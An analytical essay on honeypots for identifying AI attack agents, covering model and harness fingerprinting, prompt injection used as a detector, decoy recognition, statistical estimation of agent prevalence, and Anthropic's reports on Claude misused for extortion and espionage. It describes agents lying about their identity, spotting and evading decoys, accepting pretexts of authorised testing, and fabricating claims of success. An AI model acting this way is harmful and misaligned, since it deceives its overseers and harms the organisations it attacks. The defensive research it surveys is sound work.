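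A simple rule resolves most of these cases: take the first declaration that has the right format, names a language model and isn't on a blacklist of placeholders and retired models. The rule was right in 89% of runs, whereas taking the first name would have been right in 76%. It missed only one of the runs in which the true name appeared.

The blacklist makes sense for proprietary models, which nobody can use once their owner withdraws them. But anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it for years, so if its name were on the list, the rule would reject a true answer. This could matter in practice, since CrowdStrike reports that the attackers it follows use older models.

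### Comparing writing style

If an agent gives no valid name, the researchers compare its writing with samples from known models. They break each text into sequences of two to five characters and give more weight to sequences that are rare in other texts. Each text thus becomes a long list of numbers. The average of these lists over one session is the session's fingerprint, *f*, and the average fingerprint of a known model's sessions is its template, *Tₘ*. The classifier picks the model *m* with the highest value of

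cos(*f* − μ, *Tₘ* − μ)

where μ is the average of all the sample fingerprints. Subtracting it removes what the models have in common, and the cosine measures how closely the remaining differences point in the same direction. The researchers also tried more elaborate methods, which did no better on familiar models and worse on new ones.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the method under familiar conditions, on a task left out of the samples, and on a harness left out of the samples. The ranges below cover all three tests.

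| Decoy | Declared name only | Writing style only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| A2A change office | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | No text collected | – |

A random guess among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so writing style does help identify the model, but it adds only two or three percentage points to the combined result. The headline accuracy of 90% to 92% comes mostly from agents that answered truthfully on a form.

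Results for individual models ranged from 100% for Grok 4.6 to 79% for Hy3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash belongs to the family that the FBI found most often in attackers' Artex installations. The combined method identified this model in 93% of runs, compared with 38% for style alone.

These results may be somewhat too good because the researchers revised each decoy over several rounds using five of the same 15 models. They chose those five because they were the hardest to identify. The tests show that the method copes with a new task or harness, but not how it handles a new model, since it already had samples from all 15.

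### Closed-set and open-set tests

*Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse websites, describes the two ways to test such a classifier. In a closed-set test, every session comes from an agent in the training data, and the classifier only has to pick the right one. In an open-set test, some sessions come from agents that were not in the training data, and the classifier should label these "unknown". The study sets up the open-set test by leaving one agent out of training, and repeats this for each agent in turn.

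Pasquini and colleagues call their style classifier open-set because adding a new model takes only a few sample attacks and no retraining. But their accuracy figures are closed-set, meaning that every model tested was already in the samples. The classifier always picks the nearest template, so it would label an unfamiliar model as a familiar one. A model that isn't in the samples can be identified only by a declared name.

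*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) shows roughly how much harder the open-set problem is. Its method identifies the model inside a coding agent by setting the agent special programming tasks. Across 24 models, it was right more than 95% of the time in closed-set tests. When it also had to detect when a model was not one of the known ones, it reached about 80% balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on known and unknown models. Random guessing would score 50% on that measure, so the drop is larger than it looks. A defender would probably do worse, because they can't set an intruder these tasks.

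Trace, which Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026) built to identify models from the commands they type on a honeypot, has the highest accuracy of all the methods. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it named the right model family in 98% of sessions, in a closed-set test with seven models and a single scenario. This doesn't show that Trace is the better method, because each model came from a different family and Trace never had to separate closely related models. Pasquini's panel did include such models, among them GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, and style alone recognised GLM-5.3 in only 21% of runs.

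### Probing the harness

The harness has little effect on what an agent writes, but it determines what input the model receives and how long its commands may run. The fourth decoy, which imitates a system for updating a group of remote machines, tests for differences in both without asking the visitor anything.

Its log contains three fake credentials in different formats. To protect their users' secrets, some harnesses shorten credentials before the model reads them. Hermes Agent shortens two of the three, OpenClaw shortens a different pair, and OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code leave all three unchanged. If a visitor tries to log in with a shortened credential, the way it was shortened reveals the harness. Every agent sees at least one credential in full, so the attack can continue.

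The decoy also delays its answer to one request by 150 seconds. Some harnesses cancel a slow command after a fixed time, some leave it running while the model does other things, and some wait. Finally, the decoy records whether several checks arrive together or one after another, because harnesses differ in whether they run a model's commands in parallel.

This method identified the right harness in 92% of runs over four harnesses. The researchers had written the rules beforehand from the source code of about twenty harnesses, rather than fitting them to the test. In 44% of runs, the evidence came from behaviour that only the harness could explain, and these identifications were all correct. Most of the rest relied on signs that the model could have produced itself, for example by choosing to run its commands one at a time. Three of the six errors came from sessions of only four to six requests,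 which were too short to trigger the probes.

Artex was not among the four harnesses. The test paired Claude Code and Claude Opus 5 only with each other, so it can't fully separate the harness's behaviour from the model's.

### Agents told to lie

An attacker can tell an agent to hide its identity. To test the effect, the researchers instructed six models to give a particular false name and never reveal their real ones. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. The accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%, and the combined method's accuracy fell too, because it uses a declared name whenever there is a valid one.

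Writing style remained much more reliable, at 77% with the instruction and 81% without it. The agents were told only to lie about their names, so the test gives little evidence about an attacker who also tries to disguise their writing style. The 77% is also well above the results in the main test, which covered 15 models and seven tasks, while this one covered six models and one task.

The researchers propose trusting a declared name only if they already hold a template for that model, and otherwise relying on style. This raised accuracy against agents that gave false names from 8% to 79%. However, all three false names in the test belonged to models outside the panel of 15, which is the kind of false name this method catches.

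The fix would also make new models harder to discover. In a small trial on the internet, the decoys recorded an agent identified as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness. Neither had been in the laboratory tests. The classifier had no template for that model, so the identification presumably came from a declared name. Under the stricter rule, the classifier would have assigned the agent to the known model with the most similar writing.

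### The decline of prompt injection as a detector

Palisade's honeypot relied on planted instructions, which worked on GPT-4o agents in 2024. An appendix to *Say Shibboleth* compares that approach with the newer decoys. Five models attacked versions of the MCP server three times each. One version required a model name to connect. Two others contained a message, supposedly from the user, that told the agent to report its model and harness to a certain address.

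Agents gave the true name in the required field in 14 of 15 runs, but in none of the 30 runs with the planted message. Every agent that received the message recognised it as prompt injection during the attack, and in 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could assess on this point, the agent also called the server a honeypot or trap because of it. The agents kept attacking but told their operators, so a real attacker could then avoid the server and warn others. No agent treated the required field as hostile during the attack.

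The agents still responded to the planted message 27 times, sending the address something such as an empty reply or an invented name. Palisade wanted to know only whether a visitor could read and act on instructions, and a false answer may show that as well as a true one. Prompt injection has therefore lost more of its value for identifying a model than for detecting one. The test also used a published message word for word, and a new one might work better.

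Models learn resistance to injection in training, and attackers can add their own protections. *Cybersecurity AI* reported in August 2025 that unprotected attack agents were vulnerable to all 14 forms of injection tested, and that one group of encoded messages worked in 39 of 40 attempts. With filters and other checks added to the harness, none of 140 attempts succeeded. An old model in a well-protected harness may therefore be as hard to catch with injections as a new one.

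*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives broader evidence from a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 injection attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. These rates would underestimate what a honeypot could achieve, because injections in the competition had to produce a harmful action and conceal it, whereas a honeypot needs only a harmless response. A defender could also reuse the injections that worked.

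### Agents that recognise the decoy

All these methods require the agent to stay and interact. According to *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026), a script usually keeps attacking a decoy once it has started, but an agent can reconsider whether the target is worth the effort.

How often AI agents recognise a honeypot depends heavily on what their operators have told them. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, had three models attack common open-source honeypots and real services. Without special instructions, the agents identified 19% of the honeypots. When the prompt explained known signs of a honeypot, they identified 97% and mistook the real service for a honeypot 0.7% of the time. The signs appeared about equally often with and without this prompt, so the uninstructed agents had generally seen them but not concluded that the target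 was a honeypot.

This was much harder for agents in 2025. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, planted misleading text on servers to confuse AI attackers. When they warned a GPT-4o agent about such tricks, it avoided nearly all of the traps but also rejected 94% of the harmless material, which would have made it useless as an attacker. The agents in *Rouxii* used newer models and had an easier task, because they were given the specific signs of known honeypot programs. Their result applies to widely used decoys in their standard form, including Cowrie, which Palisade adapted for its honeypot.

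Less familiar decoys may stay effective for longer. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents recognise web decoys in which a language model invents the server's replies. In most configurations, the agents recognised the decoys well under 40% of the time, although they knew they could report a honeypot and leave. The agents also attacked real versions of the 16 applications that the decoys imitated, to check that they could carry out the attacks and to measure how often they mistook a real application for a honeypot.

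The decoys in *Honeyval* received an average of 78.5 requests per session, compared with 30.7 for simpler decoys that followed fixed rules. Session length also matters for identification, since several of the failures in the harness test came from sessions of six requests or fewer. But the study measures how convincing a decoy is, not whether its owner can tell an agent from anyone else.

Agents can also recognise the laboratory itself. In 20 runs of the prompt injection experiment, the agent looked up the server's name on the network and found the word "trap" in it. The researchers excluded these runs from their count of suspicious agents. In Tracebit's test network, agents noticed that the Amazon cloud was fake and found access left behind by earlier agents. Tracebit also discovered that its scoring software had missed some completed attacks. Mistakes like these can make a decoy look worse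 or better than it is.

### People and scripts among the attackers

A classifier that separates 15 AI models perfectly could still be useless on a public server. If it has been run only on AI agents, its results don't show how often it would mistake a person or a script for one. The table lists what produced the sessions or answers behind each result.

| Study | AI models | People | Ordinary scripts |
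|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | 15 | None | None |
| Trace | 7 | None | None |
| *Who Is Behind the Harness?* | 24 | None | None |
| Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, password test | 4 | Yes, for comparison | None |
| *Hacking the Hackers* | 21 | 47 | None |

*Known By Their Actions* explicitly assumes that the website has already used another method to establish that the visitor is an agent.

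The password test in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* compared four language models, all from 2024, with a person. The researchers inserted special characters into a password, which the person copied from an ordinary text editor and the models read as raw text. Some of the characters made the models' versions differ consistently from the person's. But a script that copies a file exactly would also keep the hidden characters, so it might look like an AI.

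*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security firm Horizon3.ai, compares AI models with professional human attackers on a larger scale. Both groups looked at samples of files and server records and marked what they would attack. The models chose about 78% of the traps and the people about 37%. Choosing a trap is therefore weak evidence that an attacker is an AI. If AI and human attackers were equally common, about two in three of those who chose a given trap would be AI. Both groups were also answering questions about samples rather than breaking into a live system.

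Outside security experiments, the internet company Akamai has examined which people its detector mistakes for AI agents on ordinary websites. These people tend to open a page, click one link and leave. An experienced intruder with a stolen password might behave much the same way.

### Which figures apply in the field

The 90% to 92% from *Say Shibboleth* is the probability of naming the right model when the visitor is an AI agent that uses one of the 15 models, engages with the decoy and hasn't been told to lie. A monitor could use the method to sort agents it has already detected by other means. It can't estimate how many of its visitors are agents from that figure or from Trace's 98%, which depends on a single scenario.

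Agents gave some name in 95% of runs, which is the closest the tests come to a sensitivity figure. An ordinary script would not know how to fill in a field that exists only on this decoy, so even a false name suggests an agent or a person. The 95% is best treated as an upper limit for real attacks, because the laboratory agents had orders to attack that particular server, whereas a real agent could move on to another. The researchers have also published their code, which helps other defenders but lets attackers study the decoys too.

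Harness identifications based on unambiguous behaviour are likely to work best outside the laboratory, because they depend on fixed settings in widely used software rather than on a model's choices. Going by the laboratory result, they would still miss more than half of sessions, and they would need checking whenever a harness changes. Outside the laboratory, the 97% from *Rouxii* is evidence only of how completely an informed attacker can see through a standard decoy, not of how many attackers give their agents such instructions.

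These experiments don't provide a false-positive rate that can be applied elsewhere, because none sent people and scripts through the same decoys as the agents. Researchers could test scripts cheaply by running common attack programs against the decoys. To test people, they would need to hire penetration testers, some of whom would have to work quickly with prepared commands, as real intruders do.

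## What a handful of detections can prove

When Reworr and Volkov published their study, Palisade's honeypot had flagged eight possible AI agents in 8,130,731 interactions. How many of the eight were real depends mostly on the honeypot's false positive rate, which nobody has measured. Screening tests for rare diseases present the same problem, and epidemiologists' formulas for those tests apply to honeypots with little change.

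### Bayes' rule for alarms

How far anyone can trust an alarm depends on the base rate of AI agents among all sessions (π), the detector's sensitivity (*s*) and its false-positive rate (*f*). In *N* sessions, the detector will produce about *Ns*π true alarms and *Nf*(1 − π) false ones. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

P(agent | alarm) = *s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π))

This is Bayes' rule, and most people who guess the answer instead of calculating it guess far too high. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber sick people by about a hundred to one.

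Axelsson then applied the rule to a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. But if it catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are true, and the network's administrator will probably start ignoring them.

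A honeypot has no ordinary users to set off false alarms. But most of its traffic comes from scripts and human attackers, and a detector looking for AI agents must avoid flagging them.

In Palisade's case, a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about eight false detections in 8,130,731 interactions. At that rate, if the interactions were independent, Palisade would have had a 57% chance of seeing eight or more detections even with no AI agents on the internet. With half that false-positive rate, a sensitivity of 50% and a base rate of one agent per million interactions, about half of the detections would be real. But that calculation assumes the base rate, which the honeypot was meant to measure.

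A single session can still prove that AI agents are attacking, as one did when an attacker ran a team of them through one of Amazon's decoys, but it is weak evidence of how common such attacks are. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens*, a guide to monitoring animal and human disease in Europe, makes the same distinction. If every test is negative, the monitor can conclude with some confidence that prevalence is below a chosen threshold, but one positive test does not show that prevalence is above it.

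### Interactions, sessions and operators

The 57% figure is based on treating each interaction as an independent trial, like a coin toss, but real interactions come in clusters. A script that happens to pass the test once will probably pass it every time it returns, and a single operator may send the same agent back repeatedly.

*OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of decoys that imitate a program for running language models, gives an idea of the size of these clusters. Over 84 days, its four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses, or about 104 per address. At the same ratio, Palisade's 8.1 million interactions would have come from about 78,000 addresses. Six of Palisade's eight detections came from two neighbouring addresses, so there may have been only three operators behind all eight. Three operators among 78,000 addresses is one in 26,000, while eight detections among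 8.1 million interactions is about one in a million. Counting operators and addresses therefore gives a rate nearly 40 times higher, though this is only an illustration because the ratio comes from a different kind of decoy.

Clustering also makes the estimate less certain. If eight independent attackers produced the eight detections, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number of attackers runs from 3.5 to 15.8, so the upper end is less than five times the lower end. If only three attackers produced them, the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and the upper end is about 14 times the lower end.

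Specialists in animal disease also have to choose what to count. Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, recommend counting herds or households in most cases. A monitor will rarely catch the first infected animal, and by the time a whole district counts as infected, the disease has already spread. In AI hacking, the equivalent of a herd is the operator, a person or group that runs one or more agents. Monitors usually see only addresses, which are an imperfect substitute.

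The session is usually the better unit for testing a detector, since a visitor who ignores a planted question on connecting will probably ignore it for the rest of the session. Many interactions may not test the detector at all. A bot that disconnects before it could have answered the question still adds to the denominator, which lowers the detection rate and the false-positive rate without making the detector better. The sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the count must all use the same unit.

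### From detections to an estimated rate

A raw count of detections includes false alarms and leaves out the agents that the detector missed. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed how to correct for both. Let *p* be the observed rate, the share of all sessions that the detector flags. It consists of true and false alarms:

*p* = *s*π + *f*(1 − π)

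Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, in which specificity is 1 − *f*:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms, and dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for missed agents. The table shows what Palisade's observed rate of 0.98 per million interactions implies about the true rate of AI agents under different assumptions. It uses interactions because Palisade did not publish the number of sessions.

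| False-positive rate, per million | True rate if sensitivity is 50% | True rate if sensitivity is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 per million | 20 per million |
| 0.5 | 1.0 per million | 10 per million |
| 0.9 | 0.2 per million | 1.7 per million |
| 1.0 | Just below zero | Just below zero |

With a false-positive rate of 0.5 per million, about four of the eight detections would be false. At 50% sensitivity, the other four would represent about eight interactions with agents, and at 5% they would represent nearly 80. Palisade's count gives no reason to prefer one row or column over another, and the estimates above zero differ by a factor of more than 100.

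The estimate in the bottom row is negative, which is impossible for a rate. According to *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), such a result means that the assumed sensitivity and specificity don't fit the observed rate. Here the mismatch is tiny, and chance could easily explain it. If the false-positive rate is one in a million, the detections are therefore consistent with there being no agents at all.

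The formula also shows how much testing a detector needs. Suppose its owner observes *n* sessions in the field, and has tried the detector on *m* known agents and *r* known scripts and people. The variance of the estimated rate, a measure of its uncertainty, is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *s*(1 − *s*)π²/*m* + *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − π)²/*r*] / (*s* − *f*)²

When agents are rare, the first term is close to *p*/*n* and the last is close to *f*/*r*. If *f* is about as large as *p*, uncertainty about false positives will dominate unless *r* is about as large as *n*. So a honeypot with millions of interactions would need millions of tests on known scripts and people.

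Edwards and colleagues give a much less extreme example. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, but its standard error was larger, at 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study used to check the test included only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive.

A 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had the same weakness. About 1.5% of people tested positive, but the test had also come out positive on three of 371 samples known to be negative. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reanalysed these data with several methods, and all but one gave a confidence interval that included zero. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) used a false-positive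 rate of 0.5%, a third of the rate at which people tested positive, and still found a second peak of probability at zero infections. Palisade's false-positive rate could be an even larger share of the rate it observed.

Researchers now have better ways to express this uncertainty than the confidence interval in Rogan and Gladen's original paper. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes that interval as performing poorly. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) describes a method by Gelman and Carpenter that carries the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity through to the final estimate and also adjusts for an unrepresentative sample. Neither approach makes up for missing test data.

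### When the count is zero

If a detector has never made a known mistake, or has never found an agent, the "rule of three" gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3/*n* on the probability of that event in each of *n* independent trials. If the event has probability *q* in each trial, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have had no adverse events, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

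The rule also shows how hard it is to validate the false-positive rate of a detector of rare events. A honeypot's owner would need about three million interactions known to come from scripts or people, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Showing that it is below one in ten million would take about 30 million, nearly twice as many interactions as Palisade recorded up to December 2025.

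Using the upper bound in Bayes' rule can be misleading. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) shows this with the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one baby in 250,000. The test was new, and all of the roughly 13,000 babies screened before her had tested negative. A false-positive rate of zero would make it certain that Casey had the disorder, while the upper bound of 3 in 13,000 would put her chance at 1.7%.

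The three researchers instead started with an assumed false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which they chose after speaking to the test's developers. They treated this as equivalent to one false positive in 1,000 earlier tests. Adding the 13,000 negative results lowered the rate to 1 in 14,000, which gave Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. Other starting assumptions that they considered reasonable give about 1% and 11%. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

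Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that assuming the upper bound of a false-positive rate only looks cautious. A higher rate makes each alarm seem less credible, so a doctor who assumes it may dismiss a sick child's positive test, and someone who judges a honeypot alarm the same way may dismiss a real AI agent. Winkler et al. recommend reporting the whole range of plausible rates, and what they imply, instead of choosing one "conservative" value.

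The rule of three also applies to a honeypot that has found no agents. Because the detector misses some agents, the upper bound on their share of sessions is 3/(*ns*), where *n* is the number of sessions and *s* is the detector's sensitivity. Suppose a honeypot records 60,000 sessions and flags none. If the detector catches every agent, agents could account for at most about 1 session in 20,000, or three in total. If it catches only 5% of them, the limit is about 1 in 1,000, or 60 sessions.

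Even this limit applies only to attackers who reach the decoy. Cameron and colleagues calculate the sensitivity of a whole surveillance system by multiplying three probabilities: that the system covers the affected herd, that someone examines the herd in time, and that the examination finds the disease. Suppose 5% of operators with AI agents ever reach a monitor's decoys, the test for agents is working half the time, and it flags half of the agents it is applied to. The monitor would then have a 1.25% chance of detecting any one operator. About 240 operators would have to be active for it to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

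Long periods without detections have misled even well-funded monitoring systems. In Nigeria, tests, including tests of sewage, found no wild poliovirus for nearly two years from July 2014. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread unnoticed for a long time. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, estimated the probability of each step in detection for all 774 of Nigeria's local government areas. They calculated that 23 months without a detection implied an 85% probability that the virus was gone. It reappeared in the northeastern state of Borno in July 2016.

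An 85% probability allows for that outcome, so the model was not necessarily wrong. An earlier study did worse, estimating from data up to March 2015 a greater than 99% chance that any surviving virus would be detected by the end of that year. Nightingale and colleagues had estimates for every step from infection to laboratory result, but nobody has published comparable estimates for AI agents and honeypots. A honeypot that finds no agents is therefore much weaker evidence of absence than Nigeria's two years without detecting polio.

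### Trends when the detector changes

Comparing counts from the same honeypot over time can avoid many of these problems if the detector's error rates stay constant, because the errors then affect every period equally. But those rates may change. *From case counts to probability sampling* notes that the Rogan-Gladen correction is unbiased in large samples only if the test's characteristics stay constant.

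Detections probably don't track the number of AI agents when a honeypot relies on planted instructions, which newer models often ignore. Suppose agents increase from 10 to 40 per million sessions in a year, while the honeypot's sensitivity falls from 50% to 5%. Ignoring false positives, published detections fall by 60%, from five per million sessions to two, even though the number of agents has quadrupled. If the number of agents had stayed the same, detections would have fallen by 90%.

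More false positives can also create an apparent increase. For example, publicity may attract curious people who type the secret command for fun. Conversely, if ordinary bots double their traffic, the number of agents per million interactions halves even though just as many agents arrive each day.

With so few detections, most real changes in the rate would be hard to detect. Palisade's dashboard added only six potential agents to its first eight between February and December 2025. Even if all 14 were genuine and independent, a 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate per interaction would run from a 60% fall to a 4.6-fold rise. The data therefore can't rule out a fourfold increase during 2025, even before allowing for any loss of sensitivity.

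### Making the counts more informative

The owner of a honeypot can measure its sensitivity by attacking it with known AI agents at regular intervals, such as every month. In the example above, these tests would reveal the fall from 50% to 5%, and the owner could then use the Rogan-Gladen correction to recover the rise from 10 to 40 agents per million. The owner needs to exclude the test sessions from the published count.

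These trials should use a variety of agents. The planted message that obtained no true names in 30 runs by Pasquini and colleagues could still have a real success rate of up to 10%, by the rule of three. But the runs involved only five models. If every run of a given model tends to go the same way, the trial amounts to five observations and the upper bound rises to 45%. Running another ten models once each would reduce this uncertainty more than running the same five again. The trials should also include the cheap and older models that attackers have been using, not only the newest ones.

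Sensitivity in such trials may differ from sensitivity against real attackers. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* reports that a blood test for the cattle disease had a sensitivity of 83% under experimental conditions but 59% in a first field study in Bulgaria. Its sensitivity was 75–80% in later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia. Honeypot owners can rarely run such field trials, because they seldom learn for certain what a real visitor was.

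Tests for false positives need variety too, because a million runs of the same script are closer to one observation than to a million. Recordings from before AI agents existed could add variety when testing detectors that rely on timing or choice of commands. They can't help test Palisade's method, because a recorded bot can't answer a new question.

Keeping some sensors unchanged helps distinguish changes in attackers from changes in the honeypot. If an owner adds new decoys and detections rise only on those, the new equipment is the likely cause. But old decoys become easier to recognise. Vero and colleagues found that AI agents identified decoys with fixed rules at a very high rate. Unchanged sensors can therefore lose sensitivity, so they also need regular tests with known agents. Running old and new decoys side by side for a few months lets the owner link the two series of detections.

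A second, independent test can greatly reduce false positives. If two tests' errors are unrelated, and one wrongly flags 1 session in 10,000 while the other wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, both will wrongly flag the same session only about once in 10 million sessions. Palisade's two tests don't fully meet this condition, because any script that somehow passed the planted question would probably be fast enough to pass the timing test too. Requiring both tests also means catching fewer agents. If two independent tests each catch half of all agents, both will catch only a quarter.

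Two tests can also help estimate sensitivity in the field. According to *Posterior-based proposals for speeding up Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019), if nobody knows who is truly infected, researchers need at least two independent results per individual to estimate prevalence and test accuracy together. Suppose a form that requires a model name identifies 40 sessions as AI agents, nearly all correctly, and a planted message also catches 10 of them. The planted message's sensitivity is then about 25%. This estimate is too high if some operators have warned their agents about decoys, because those agents may avoid both tests and be left out of the calculation.

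Finally, publishers should give denominators. For a honeypot, these include the number of sessions, distinct addresses and decoys, how many days the decoys ran, and how many visitors received the test.

The same publication should report all results from trials with known agents, scripts and people, including the failures. Smith and colleagues suggested that testing centres keep a public, current count of false positives for new medical tests. One earlier false positive among the 13,000 babies would have roughly halved Casey's estimated chance of having the disorder, from 5.3% to 2.7%. A shared record of honeypot alarms that turned out to be people or scripts would be just as useful, because each honeypot owner sees too few false alarms to estimate their rate alone.

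## What AI companies see in their own logs

When an attacker uses Claude or ChatGPT through the developer's own service, the developer doesn't have to work out whether an AI agent was involved, as the owner of a honeypot does. The developer can read the attacker's instructions, the commands the model issued through its tools, and the results that came back. It also has account details, such as an email address and the times of use. It has the same records for failed attacks as for successful ones.

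An AI company's logs cover only what happens on its own service. If an attacker copies a program out of a chat and runs it elsewhere, the company may never learn whether it worked. The logs can also show how a company's own agents escaped from a test, but the threat reports discussed here concern customers.

### From an automatic flag to a public report

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, gave one of the fullest public accounts of this process in testimony to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He discussed a September 2025 case in which a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude for espionage. One of Anthropic's automatic detectors raised an alert, and people began investigating immediately. The detectors include classifiers,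 which sort activity into harmful and harmless, and YARA rules, which search for set patterns.

Over the next ten days, the investigators banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They also shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers. Anthropic published its report on 13 November, about two months after the alert.

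According to Graham, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. That was faster than the FBI's alert about Artex, which came ten weeks or more after the first malicious use. But organisations outside Anthropic's sharing agreements had to wait for the November report. In a letter about the case, US senators Hassan and Ernst asked when Anthropic had notified the Office of the National Cyber Director.

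The hardest part is distinguishing an attack from legitimate work. The group's software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and spread them over many accounts. The operators told Claude they were doing authorised security testing. Real penetration testers make many of the same requests, so a detector that examines one request at a time will miss attacks like this or flag many honest customers. To see the pattern clearly, someone has to connect the accounts.

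Account details sometimes help identify the attacker. OpenAI (2025) linked a cluster of ChatGPT accounts to hacking groups that security firms had already described. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Graham testified that the operators in the September campaign kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. These habits are weak evidence on their own, but Anthropic also cited the group's choice of targets and the network it used to hide its location.

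### The extortion case and the espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for not releasing it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The attacker kept a file of standing instructions that presented the work as authorised testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped break into networks, and analysed the victims' finances to suggest a ransom. The attacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in the ransom notes, though the report's summary says some demands exceeded $500,000.

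Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this type of activity. The report includes an instruction file, an analysis of a victim and a ransom note, all labeled "simulated". They show what the originals were like, but outsiders can't examine them as evidence.

The espionage campaign was more autonomous. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Some coverage blurred the distinction between organisations targeted and organisations breached. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

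Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. A person chose each target, and Claude then mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. The person had to approve the move from exploration to attack, the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems, and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter account, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. A day after publication, it corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

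It isn't clear what the 80–90% is a percentage of. The full report refers to tactical work and then to total effort, while Graham's testimony refers to tasks. The report gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the combined time was at most about 14% in each example. But these timings don't show how much of the work the operator did, because Claude may do in an hour what would take a person a day.

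The percentage also leaves out the work of building the harness. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built it and that this was the hardest part of the operation. Including that work would lower Claude's share, but by less with each new target, because the group could reuse the harness.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The logs contain the model's own claims of success, so a company that counted break-ins from those claims would include some that never happened. Anthropic's "handful" is more credible because its investigators had validated those intrusions.

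### The dispute over the evidence

Many security researchers objected that the November report gave them almost nothing to check. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses the attackers used or digital fingerprints of their files. As *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, other defenders can use these to look for signs of the same attack.

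The report had none. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont added that it described only standard techniques, which existing security products could detect. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, who doubted that attackers could get results from AI models that nobody else could.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with, but had not wanted to make them public. That answers the complaint for those partners but doesn't help a company without an agreement find out whether the same group attacked it.

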